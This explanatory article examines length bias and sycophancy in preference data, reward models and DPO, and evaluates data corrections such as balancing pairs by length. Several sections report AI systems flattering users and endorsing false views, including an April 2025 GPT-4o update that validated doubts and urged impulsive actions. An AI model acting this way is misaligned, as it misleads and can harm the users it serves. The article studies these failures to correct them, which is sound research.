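# Correcting length and agreement bias in preference data by reweighting, balancing and relabeling

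## Preference pairs, reward models and surface features

Length bias and agreement bias are two systematic errors in the data that developers use to tune chat models. Each comparison in the data contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The marked response tends to be longer, and in some settings it also tends to side with the user, so a model tuned on such comparisons learns to be wordy and to flatter. Researchers have tried to correct these biases at several points in training, in some cases by changing the comparisons themselves. Following one comparison through training makes it easier to see what such a change can affect.

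### One comparison, from label to trained model

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several biases in models of human preference with the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer is a single sentence: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other makes the same three points in four times as many words, using "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles. If a labeler picks the longer answer, it is labeled chosen and the shorter one rejected. The prompt and the two labeled answers form a preference pair.

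Preference data can favor longer responses even when the labels don't come from paid annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in preference training, found that the preferred response tended to be longer in all three datasets it used. In the first, human judges labeled answers to open-ended questions. In the second, the labels came from Stack Exchange upvotes. In the third, a model wrote both responses, and the label depended on the prompt. For example, a response counted as worse if the prompt had asked for unhelpful output.

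*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect preference labels, and train a reward model on the labeled pairs to give a response a numerical score. The reward model is often the fine-tuned model with an extra layer on top that outputs the score. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

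The second phase rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any difference t into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

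loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the long exercise answer one point above the short one, in agreement with the label, and 1.31 if it scores the short answer one point higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer about exercise would not change it.

The third phase trains the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution differs from the starting model's. The exact solution is to multiply the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescale the results to sum to one.

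Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on that solution. They rearranged the equation for the best policy under a given reward to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a response is then β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the starting model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, so DPO can replace the score with the scaled log-ratio and train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also links this simplification to more stable training. DPO uses the same pairs and the same form of loss as reward-model training, so labelers' habits can still affect the policy, and a correction to the pairs can serve either method.

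### Why almost any difference between the responses can lower the loss

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on scores and labels, so a reward model can reduce it by using any property of the text that helps its scores match the labels, whether or not that property reflects quality. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 60% of pairs, and a reward model's only input is which response is longer. If it scores both responses equally, its average loss is 0.693 per pair. If it gives the longer response a bonus of 0.41 points (the log of 60/40), the average loss falls to 0.673. This reduction is small, but gradient descent will still teach the model to favor length, and a smaller reduction would be available even if the longer response were chosen in only 51% of pairs.

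Reward models can use many features besides length. A feature then keeps its bonus only to the extent that it predicts the labels better than the other features the model has learned. This reduces bias less than one might hope, because counting words is much easier than checking a claim about cortisol.

The third phase can then magnify the bonus. With a bonus of 0.41 and β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy makes the longer of two otherwise equal responses about 58 times as likely as the shorter, if they started out equally likely. The labelers had preferred the longer response by a ratio of only 1.5. This figure of 58 is idealized. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the same solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and note that deployed systems only approximate it. Still, the figure gives some idea of how a mild preference in the labels might become a strong one in the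 policy.

A feature that both responses share cancels out of the difference in their rewards, so the pair gives the reward model no information about it. Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement: only a pair in which one response endorses the user's view and the other corrects it can shift the relative reward of endorsing. In their analysis, provided that the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers' choices, whether endorsement gets the higher reward depends on the average log-odds with which labelers pick the endorsing response, which is different from how many comparisons it wins. Suppose an endorsing response is compared with ten equally likely corrections. Labelers prefer it to nine of them with probability 0.6, but they prefer the tenth, an exceptionally good correction, 99 times in 100. The endorsing response is favored in nine of the ten comparisons, yet the average log-odds are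 slightly negative (about −0.09), so the fitted reward leans toward correcting the user. In principle, a dataset could have equal numbers of wins on each side and still produce a gap in reward.

Length, formatting, confident tone and agreement are all surface features, meaning that they can predict the label without being what makes a response good. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a feature is any function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for some interpretable surface attribute. A feature is spurious if the expected true quality of the response does not depend on it when the prompt and all the other features are held fixed. Preference data alone cannot fully settle which features are spurious, because many different reward functions explain the same comparisons. For example, it may be impossible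 to tell from the data whether an answer won because it was thorough or because it only looked thorough. Surface features also correlate with one another, so suppressing one can lead the trained policy to exploit another, which is called bias substitution.

These problems also occur outside chat models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noise in the stated preferences and an incomplete view of the situation could each worsen the reward an agent learns from preferences. Optimizing a bad reward then moved the agent away from the reward's training data, toward behavior with a high learned reward but a low true reward.

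### The two biases, and what is legitimate in each

Length bias is a preference for the longer response beyond what its content justifies. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote the exercise example to show verbosity, and much of the long answer is padding, but it also names jogging and cycling and suggests at least 30 minutes a day. A reader who wanted to know how much exercise to do could reasonably prefer it, so a label in its favor isn't clear evidence of length bias.

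Agreement bias, or sycophancy, is a preference for the response that endorses the user's view beyond what the facts justify. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and add that it is probably Sydney. One response confirms Sydney, and the other politely says it is Canberra. A label that favors the first response shows the bias. Researchers define the bias differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues include validation in general, and their flattering answer to the exercise question praises the user for asking it, although the user has asserted nothing. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false view. The narrower definition seems more workable for repairing labels, because the labeler can check whether the user's view is false.

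Shapira and colleagues suggest that some labelers side with a user who is wrong because they favor whichever answer feels more supportive, and that others do so because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst where the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. In either case, the bias favors the user's view, whichever side of a debate that is. Filling a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both camps will not cancel it, because the labels can reward agreement with the user in both.

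Neither length nor agreement is pure noise. Some requests, such as for a full proof or the steps of a tax return, need long answers. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to optimize, since a longer answer can be more informative. Lamparth and colleagues collect supporting evidence from published work. Reward scores rise with length when the added text carries real information, and the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would fit diminishing returns.

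*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats a reward model's score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bias term that depends only on length. To estimate the bias term, it assumes that the underlying difference in quality between two responses averages zero, whatever their lengths. That assumption is false on prompts where thorough answers are better, so subtracting the estimated bias will also subtract some quality.

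Agreement is harder to correct than length because some users are right. Shapira and colleagues deliberately define their measure of agreement without reference to truth, but their proposed remedy penalizes agreement only on prompts that convey a false view. A penalty on all agreement would push the policy to contradict users who are right. A program can count words, but separating warranted from unwarranted agreement requires knowing the answer, and some prompts have no settled answer. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested sycophancy with opinionated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", where it is not obvious how much agreement the facts justify.

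### Five ways to change the pairs

A data correction changes the preference pairs and leaves the loss and the training procedure unchanged or nearly unchanged. The exercise pair, in which the long answer was chosen, can illustrate the five main kinds of correction.

- Matching discards pairs, possibly including this one, until the chosen response is no longer systematically longer than the rejected one.
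- Reweighting keeps the pair but multiplies its loss by a number below one, while pairs in which the shorter answer won count for more.
- Rewriting creates a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response of which one has been through a rewrite so that, ideally, a single feature such as length differs.
- Adding ties brings in new pairs of equally good responses, one plain and one padded, and trains the reward model to favor neither.
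- Relabeling submits the pair to an AI judge, a language model that decides under written principles which response is better, and reverses the label if the judge prefers the short answer.

Other methods leave the preference pairs unchanged and modify the training loss, the reward score or the model's internals. Huang and colleagues, for example, subtract their bias term from the reward score. Methods that modify the internals can find a direction in the network's activations that tracks length and remove that direction's contribution.

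## How strong length and agreement biases are in preference data and reward models

Researchers have to measure the bias to tell whether a correction to the preference pairs has worked. They measure length and agreement bias in the labels, the reward model's scores and the policy's responses, and the results can differ a lot. For example, a slight bias in the labels can accompany a very strong one in the scores.

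### Length in the labels and in the scores

The simplest measure of length bias in the labels is how often the longer response is preferred. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that it was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, which uses human judgments; 59.6% in Stack, which uses Stack Exchange upvotes; and 63.1% in RLCD, in which a model wrote both responses.

They then trained a reward model on each dataset. For each prompt, they took eight responses and computed the Pearson correlation between length and score, which is 1 if the scores rise in a straight line with length and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table gives the average correlation, the reward model's accuracy in predicting labels, and the share of the policy's later gain in reward that length does not explain.

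| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Reward-length correlation | Reward model accuracy | Reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% | 27% |

WebGPT has the mildest length skew in its labels but the highest correlation between length and reward score, probably because its reward model learned little besides length. A correlation does not depend on the size of the bonus for length. If a reward model gave every extra word a thousandth of a point and ignored everything else, the correlation would be 1. The WebGPT reward model beat the rule "pick the longer one" by only about six percentage points. Singhal and colleagues' observations during training also fit this explanation. In most pairs, the two responses got similar scores. Where the scores were far apart, the longer response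 usually had the higher one, and this was also true of most of the pairs that the model got confidently wrong.

The last column of the table shows how much of the policy's gain in reward remains after controlling for length. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after reinforcement learning into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band, where a gain can't come from length. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and almost none of the gain in reward remained within bands. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because its responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

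They also trained policies on a reward that measured only closeness to a target length. These policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favor length, so I would not conclude that longer answers were better.

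 The experiments also used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the correlations are not a guide to current reward models.

### Separating length from what comes with it

In ordinary data, longer responses are often more thorough, so a correlation between reward and length may partly reflect quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate length from quality with counterfactual pairs. A language model first rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, for example by padding it, then rewrote the padded version to remove the padding and produce the baseline. If the original response had been the baseline, any polish or clumsiness from rewriting would have appeared in only one response of each pair.

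They computed two measures on these pairs. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three human judges. An ideal reward model would have a miscalibration rate of zero and the same skew rate as people, which need not be 50%. Both measures are necessary. If people prefer the exaggerated version in 40 of 100 pairs and a reward model prefers it in 40 of the other 60, the skew rates match even though the miscalibration rate is 80%.

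Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. The models preferred the verbose version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with list formatting in 89.5%. Averaged over five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, a poor result given that coin flips would disagree about half the time. Each feature had only 100 queries, however, so the verbosity figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and the evidence of a bias toward verbosity is much weaker than that of a bias toward lists.

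Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the features with preferences on the rewritten pairs. The mean correlation was −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this ignores the opposite signs, which seem more important. On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward model favored them.

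Both of these numbers come from rewritten pairs, not from the training data, so they don't measure how far training amplified a bias in the labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with list formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had it, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had it. Even if no labeler likes padding, a reward model could learn from such data that a feature tends to accompany good answers, and then reward that feature in a rewritten response that is no better for having it.

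*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, tests for the same problem with correct and incorrect answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how it works. The prompts cover chat, code, math and safety, and each has a correct and an incorrect response. Each response comes in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits:

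- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that responded only to elaborate style would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. In one breakdown of the *RM-Bench* results, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, came close, scoring 87%, 46% and 8%. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork scored 99%, 99% and 97%. A model can also have the opposite bias. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of preference data scored 32% on Easy and 94% on Hard, so it apparently favored plain answers. A correction that goes too far would produce the same pattern, and someone who looked only at the Hard score would mistake it for a success.

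### Agreement in human preferences

Researchers have used language models to label agreement because a program can't count it the way it counts words. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. The comparison covered 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of new pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was about as accurate, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what that model had learned.

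With the other features held fixed, a single feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs helped a response win and was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped. The regression estimates one average effect of agreement and doesn't separate users who are right from users who are wrong.

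Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model behind Claude 2. Selecting responses more strongly for high scores increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. They then made a second version of the reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers, and selecting with this version gave more truthful responses. The original reward model had apparently learned something about truth that its default scores did not fully reflect.

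Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They sampled conversations from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment (which has annotators in five countries) and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time on two validation sets. The table gives the agreeability gap in percentage points. This gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response is more validating than the other, minus the share in which it is less validating.

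| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak, and often largest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF mostly fits this description because annotators favored validation much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena is a serious exception because its largest reported gap in favor of validation is on invalid moral claims, where a model should push back.

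This may be because Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging responses in their own conversations. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that agreement bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. But the datasets also differ in their users, claims and instructions, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause.

The agreement bias looks weak partly because many comparisons are ties, in which both responses validate the user equally. Excluding ties, the more validating response wins about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the length skews that Singhal and colleagues found, which were enough to produce strong correlations between length and scores. Ties still dilute the signal, though, because they carry no information about agreement.

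Reward models may not prefer agreement more than people do. On the opinionated questions that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, their four reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or somewhat less. The general-purpose language models chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%, so replacing human labels with an AI judge's could increase agreement bias.

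### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed agreement bias. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift. The company had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

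OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so the explanation doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Thumbs ratings also differ from preference pairs because the user rates a single response. OpenAI also mentioned memory as an influence in some cases, and later evidence makes this plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Correcting preference pairs might not remove an effect that comes from the prompt.

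OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because users may like a model for being sycophantic.

### Two routes from the data into the model

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze how a surface feature acquires influence during preference training. They study log-linear policies, for which the difference in DPO's implicit reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. Some features are core, meaning that the preference really depends on them, and the others are spurious. A follow-up, Moya, Matlia and colleagues' *Selective Tie Learning* (2026),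 states the two routes compactly:

- Mean difference: μ_s = E[Δφ_s] is not zero
- Leakage: Σ_sc = E[Δφ_s Δφ_c] is not zero

Here Δφ_s is the chosen response's value on a spurious feature minus the rejected response's, Δφ_c is the same difference for a core feature, and E is the average over the distribution of pairs.

The mean difference between chosen and rejected responses affects training from the first step. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every pair has an implicit reward difference of zero and counts equally in the first update. Each pair moves the weights in the direction of its own feature differences, so the combined update follows the average difference. If chosen responses are 20 words longer on average, length gets a positive weight.

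Leakage is less obvious because it can occur even when the mean length difference is zero. Suppose every chosen response is more thorough than the rejected one. In half the pairs, it is two units more thorough and one unit longer. In the other half, it is one unit more thorough and one unit shorter. The average length difference is zero, so the first training step gives weight only to thoroughness. The model then fits the pairs with the larger thoroughness difference better, so the pairs with the smaller difference have more influence on the next step. The chosen response is shorter in all of those pairs, so training starts to penalize length, although no labeler objected to it. If the chosen response were instead longer in those pairs and shorter in the rest, training would start to reward length.

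A model can therefore still learn a length bias from a dataset in which chosen and rejected responses have equal average length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which applies the analysis to training on facts, notes that cancelling the mean difference doesn't remove leakage. Agreement can leak in a similar way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, rewarding validation may be justified, but the model may still learn a broader association between agreement and reward.

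More data of the same kind removes neither route, because both quantities are properties of the distribution, and a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise. With 1,000 pairs like WebGPT's, the longer response would win 55.7% of the time, give or take about three percentage points. With a million pairs, the margin would shrink to about a tenth of a point, but the figure would still settle at 55.7%, not 50%. Extra data does reduce the accidental correlations found in small samples.

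Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, stress that the problem can arise even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. In the example above, the more thorough response always won. The correlation does no harm in the ideal case where the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the log-odds are a weighted sum of core features the model can represent. The loss is then lowest when spurious features have no weight. Perfectly consistent labels don't meet this condition, because under the formula the better response must sometimes lose.

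It is unclear how far the analysis carries over to large language models, because they have no fixed list of core and spurious features. But the analysis suggests that a correction has to change the distribution of pairs, as Moya and colleagues do by adding ties.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

The theorems in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cover the next stage, in which a policy learns to maximize the reward. For a prompt that conveys a false view, Shapira and colleagues divide the responses into those that endorse the view and those that correct it. In the ideal solution, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. The share of endorsing responses therefore rises exactly when their average multiplier is higher than that of the correcting responses, where both averages weight each response by its probability under the starting model.

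The largest effect in the regression by Sharma and colleagues is a six-point advantage, which means winning about 56% of comparisons and corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.24. Suppose that responses that endorse the false view get this bonus, that rewards are otherwise equal, and that the starting model endorses the view 20% of the time. With β at 1, the share of responses endorsing it rises to 24%. With β at 0.1, which allows the policy to move much further from the starting model, the share rises to 74%.

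The effect also depends on how often the starting model endorses the false view. If it does so in only 1 of 1,000 responses, the same bonus at β = 0.1 raises the share to about 1%. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to the product of the starting shares of endorsing and correcting responses, so it is small when the model almost always corrects the user.

Under weak optimization, the policy shifts toward whichever group has the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the shift. Suppose every correcting response scores 0.5, while 99% of endorsing responses score 0 and 1% score 3. Correcting responses have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 they also have the higher average multiplier, 1.65 against 1.19. At β = 0.5, endorsing responses have the higher average multiplier, 5.0 against 2.7, and sycophancy increases.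 A reward model could therefore score correcting responses higher on average and still produce a sycophantic policy.

Another theorem covers best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This selection makes endorsement more common if endorsing responses are overrepresented near the top of the reward ranking, and a larger N puts more weight on the very top. The theorem describes the procedure exactly, unlike the result for reinforcement learning.

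Linking labelers' average log-odds to the reward assumes that the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices. If it doesn't, a positive average still means a higher average reward for endorsement, as long as the average log-odds are large enough to outweigh the model's error.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with an added mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

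This is partly expected, since the same scores that defined the groups also selected the responses. But a different model wrote the responses used to sort the prompts, so the test shows that the tilt carries over from one model's responses to another's. Shapira and colleagues also found that a policy trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting model, even though the rewards favored correction on most prompts.

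## Matching pairs on length by discarding data

Matching is the easiest correction to carry out because a program can measure length and the remaining pairs keep their original text and labels. Its drawback is that it discards data. The amount discarded and what the reward model learns from the rest both depend on the rule for choosing which pairs to remove.

### Balancing the length gaps or removing them

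Singhal and colleagues balanced their data as follows:

1. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's length in tokens from the chosen response's. The difference is positive if the longer response won.
2. Sort the pairs into bins 10 tokens wide. The bin for chosen responses that are 20–29 tokens longer has a counterpart for those that are 20–29 tokens shorter.
3. Compare each bin with its counterpart and discard pairs at random from the fuller one until the two are equally full.

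If the first bin holds 300 pairs and its counterpart holds 200, balancing them discards 100 of the 300 at random. Each pair in the first bin has a one-in-three chance of being dropped, regardless of how good its longer answer was.

After balancing, the longer response wins half the time, however large the length gap. The 0.41-point length bonus reduced the loss when longer responses won 60% of the time, but now it raises the average loss from 0.693 to 0.714, so training pushes the bonus back toward zero.

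The label skew limits how many pairs matching can keep. If the longer response wins in a share p of the pairs, at most a share 2(1 − p) can be kept, which is about 89% of WebGPT, 81% of Stack and 74% of RLCD. The actual share can be lower because a bin is discarded entirely when its counterpart is empty.

A stricter rule keeps only pairs with responses of nearly equal length, and it usually discards far more data. In *Patterning in Practice*, 17,029 of 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, or 23%, differed by fewer than 30 words. Large gaps are also common in newer data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes two sets of preference pairs before filtering. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was longer by at least 538 tokens in one set and 564 in the other.

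The reward model also learns different things under the two rules. Balanced data contains many pairs with a large length gap, and the longer response loses as often as it wins, so the model can learn not to favor length. Near-equal pairs provide almost no training signal about length. If the reward model starts out biased toward long answers, training on these pairs does little to correct the bias, and the model may later have to score responses that differ by 500 tokens. However, near-equal pairs leave less room for leakage, because a length difference that is always small can't covary much with anything.

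Near-equal pairs may also be less useful for training. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO needed a high contrast between the two responses. An early attempt to improve the data by using better models to write the responses brought no gain, probably because both responses were now too good. If big differences in quality often come with big differences in length, a strict length filter will remove some of the most informative pairs. A developer could check this conjecture by comparing quality ratings before and after filtering.

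Neither rule controls for other surface features. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. When a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrote the chosen responses and a 1-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 47.7% of pairs, and the median difference was zero characters. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, the figures were 43.8% and −8 characters. Length was therefore a weak clue to which response was chosen in both sets.

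A simple classifier could still tell chosen from rejected responses by style. The study tested it on an OLMo pairing with minimal length bias and on a more extreme pairing of other models. Given a random chosen response and a random rejected one, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 83% of the time on both pairings, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the OLMo pairing with DPO also gave poor results, which the study attributes to such stylistic shortcuts. A developer could match on style too, but each added feature multiplies the number of bins and leaves fewer pairs in each.

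### What balancing did to the first reward models

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the original and balanced versions of their three datasets. The correlation is again between length and score.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, original | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
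| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's correlation with length, along with nearly everything else the model had learned. Its accuracy of 52.6% is barely distinguishable from chance with about 1,600 test pairs, and a model that scored responses at random would also have a correlation near zero. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the reward model had almost no correlation with length and was still more accurate than always picking the longer response (59.6%).

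RLCD stayed biased, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models remain vulnerable to easy features such as length even after balancing. They also tried removing the easy examples by training a new model on only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, roughly half of each dataset. The correlation with length fell only to 0.57 on RLCD and 0.67 on WebGPT, so the easy examples can't fully explain the bias.

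Two properties of RLCD may have contributed to the remaining correlation of 0.62. Its responses average 45 tokens, so a 10-token bin is coarse. Across two matched bins, the chosen response could be nine tokens longer in one and one token shorter in the other. The labels also came from prompts that asked for helpful or unhelpful output. A reward model that learned to recognize helpful content might score longer responses higher because they contain more of it, and some of the correlation would then not be bias. Leakage could also have preserved some of the correlation.

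### Where the lost accuracy went

Accuracy fell by seven to nine percentage points on all three datasets. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop, but the low-confidence experiment suggests that they are not the main cause on WebGPT. A reward model trained on about half the WebGPT pairs reached 58.8%, six points more than the balanced one. On Stack, the same procedure gave 59.5%, slightly worse than balancing. Accuracy evidently depends on which pairs remain as well as how many. However, this is an imperfect control because the low-confidence pairs were not a random half. A reward model trained on a random subset as large as the balanced one would be a better control.

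The test data is another likely cause. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs but tested every reward model on the same held-out pairs, in which longer responses still tended to win. A model that has stopped using length must lose some accuracy on those pairs, even if it scores responses equally well on everything else.

A later replication lets us estimate this effect. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same balancing to WebGPT, with Vicuna-7B as the base model. It divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" ones, in which the chosen response was longer, and "length-neutral" ones, in which it was shorter. The failure rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher.

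| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Rank correlation of score with length | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Failure rate, longer response chosen | 19.5% | 44.3% |
| Failure rate, shorter response chosen | 64.2% | 37.2% |

The balanced model did much better here than in the 2023 test, so balancing WebGPT does not always cause a drop to 52.6%. The difference may come from the base model or the training setup.

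Lamparth and colleagues cite the rise from 19.5% to 44.3% as evidence that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* motivates the split with real differences between questions. A request to explain something "like I'm five" may call for detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a direct answer. But the experiment assigned pairs to the two groups only by which response won, without checking whether the annotators were right to prefer the longer one. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the longer responses' wins may reflect the length bias that balancing is meant to remove.

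Some of the rise is also automatic. A reward model that always picked the longer response would never fail on the first group and would always fail on the second, so any correction that weakens the preference for length moves failures from the second group to the first. If the two groups counted equally, the loss of accuracy would disappear, because the failure rates would give an accuracy of 58.2% for the original model and 59.2% for the balanced one.

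Balancing lowered the reward model's test score by about three points. Whether that made the model worse depends on why longer responses win more often in the test data. If they are better answers, the model did get worse, but if the labelers preferred length itself, it lost those points because it stopped reproducing their mistake. The labels don't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to judge whether the additional text in the winning answers was worth having.

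(The figures also contain a small inconsistency. The original model's failure rates imply that about 59% of the test pairs are length-sensitive, which would put the balanced model's accuracy at 58.6% instead of 59.1%. The gap is too small to affect the argument.)

In Bu and colleagues' further tests, the amount of accuracy lost to balancing varied a lot. On dialogue data from HH-RLHF, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.32 while accuracy hardly changed, from 63.4% to 63.3%. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.36 to −0.05 and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.2%. With other base models, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.7 points for Vicuna-13B. Their own method leaves the pairs unchanged and adds a component that estimates from the prompt how much length should count. On the main WebGPT test, it reached 63.2% accuracy with a correlation of −0.02, so removing the correlation doesn't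 have to reduce accuracy.

### Shorter policies

Balancing had a strong effect on the policies, and sometimes made them write less than the starting model. Singhal and colleagues reported these results, in which a language-model judge compared each policy with one trained on the original data:

| Dataset | Starting model's length | Original policy's length | Balanced policy's length | Balanced policy's win rate |
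|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 148 tokens | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 82 tokens | 44% |

Singhal and colleagues gave no policy result for WebGPT, where the balanced reward model was close to chance. On Stack, the balanced policy won with much shorter answers, which is especially informative because such judges often favor longer ones. They suspect that Stack has other features that are easy to learn. On RLCD, the judge's bias toward length may explain part of the loss.

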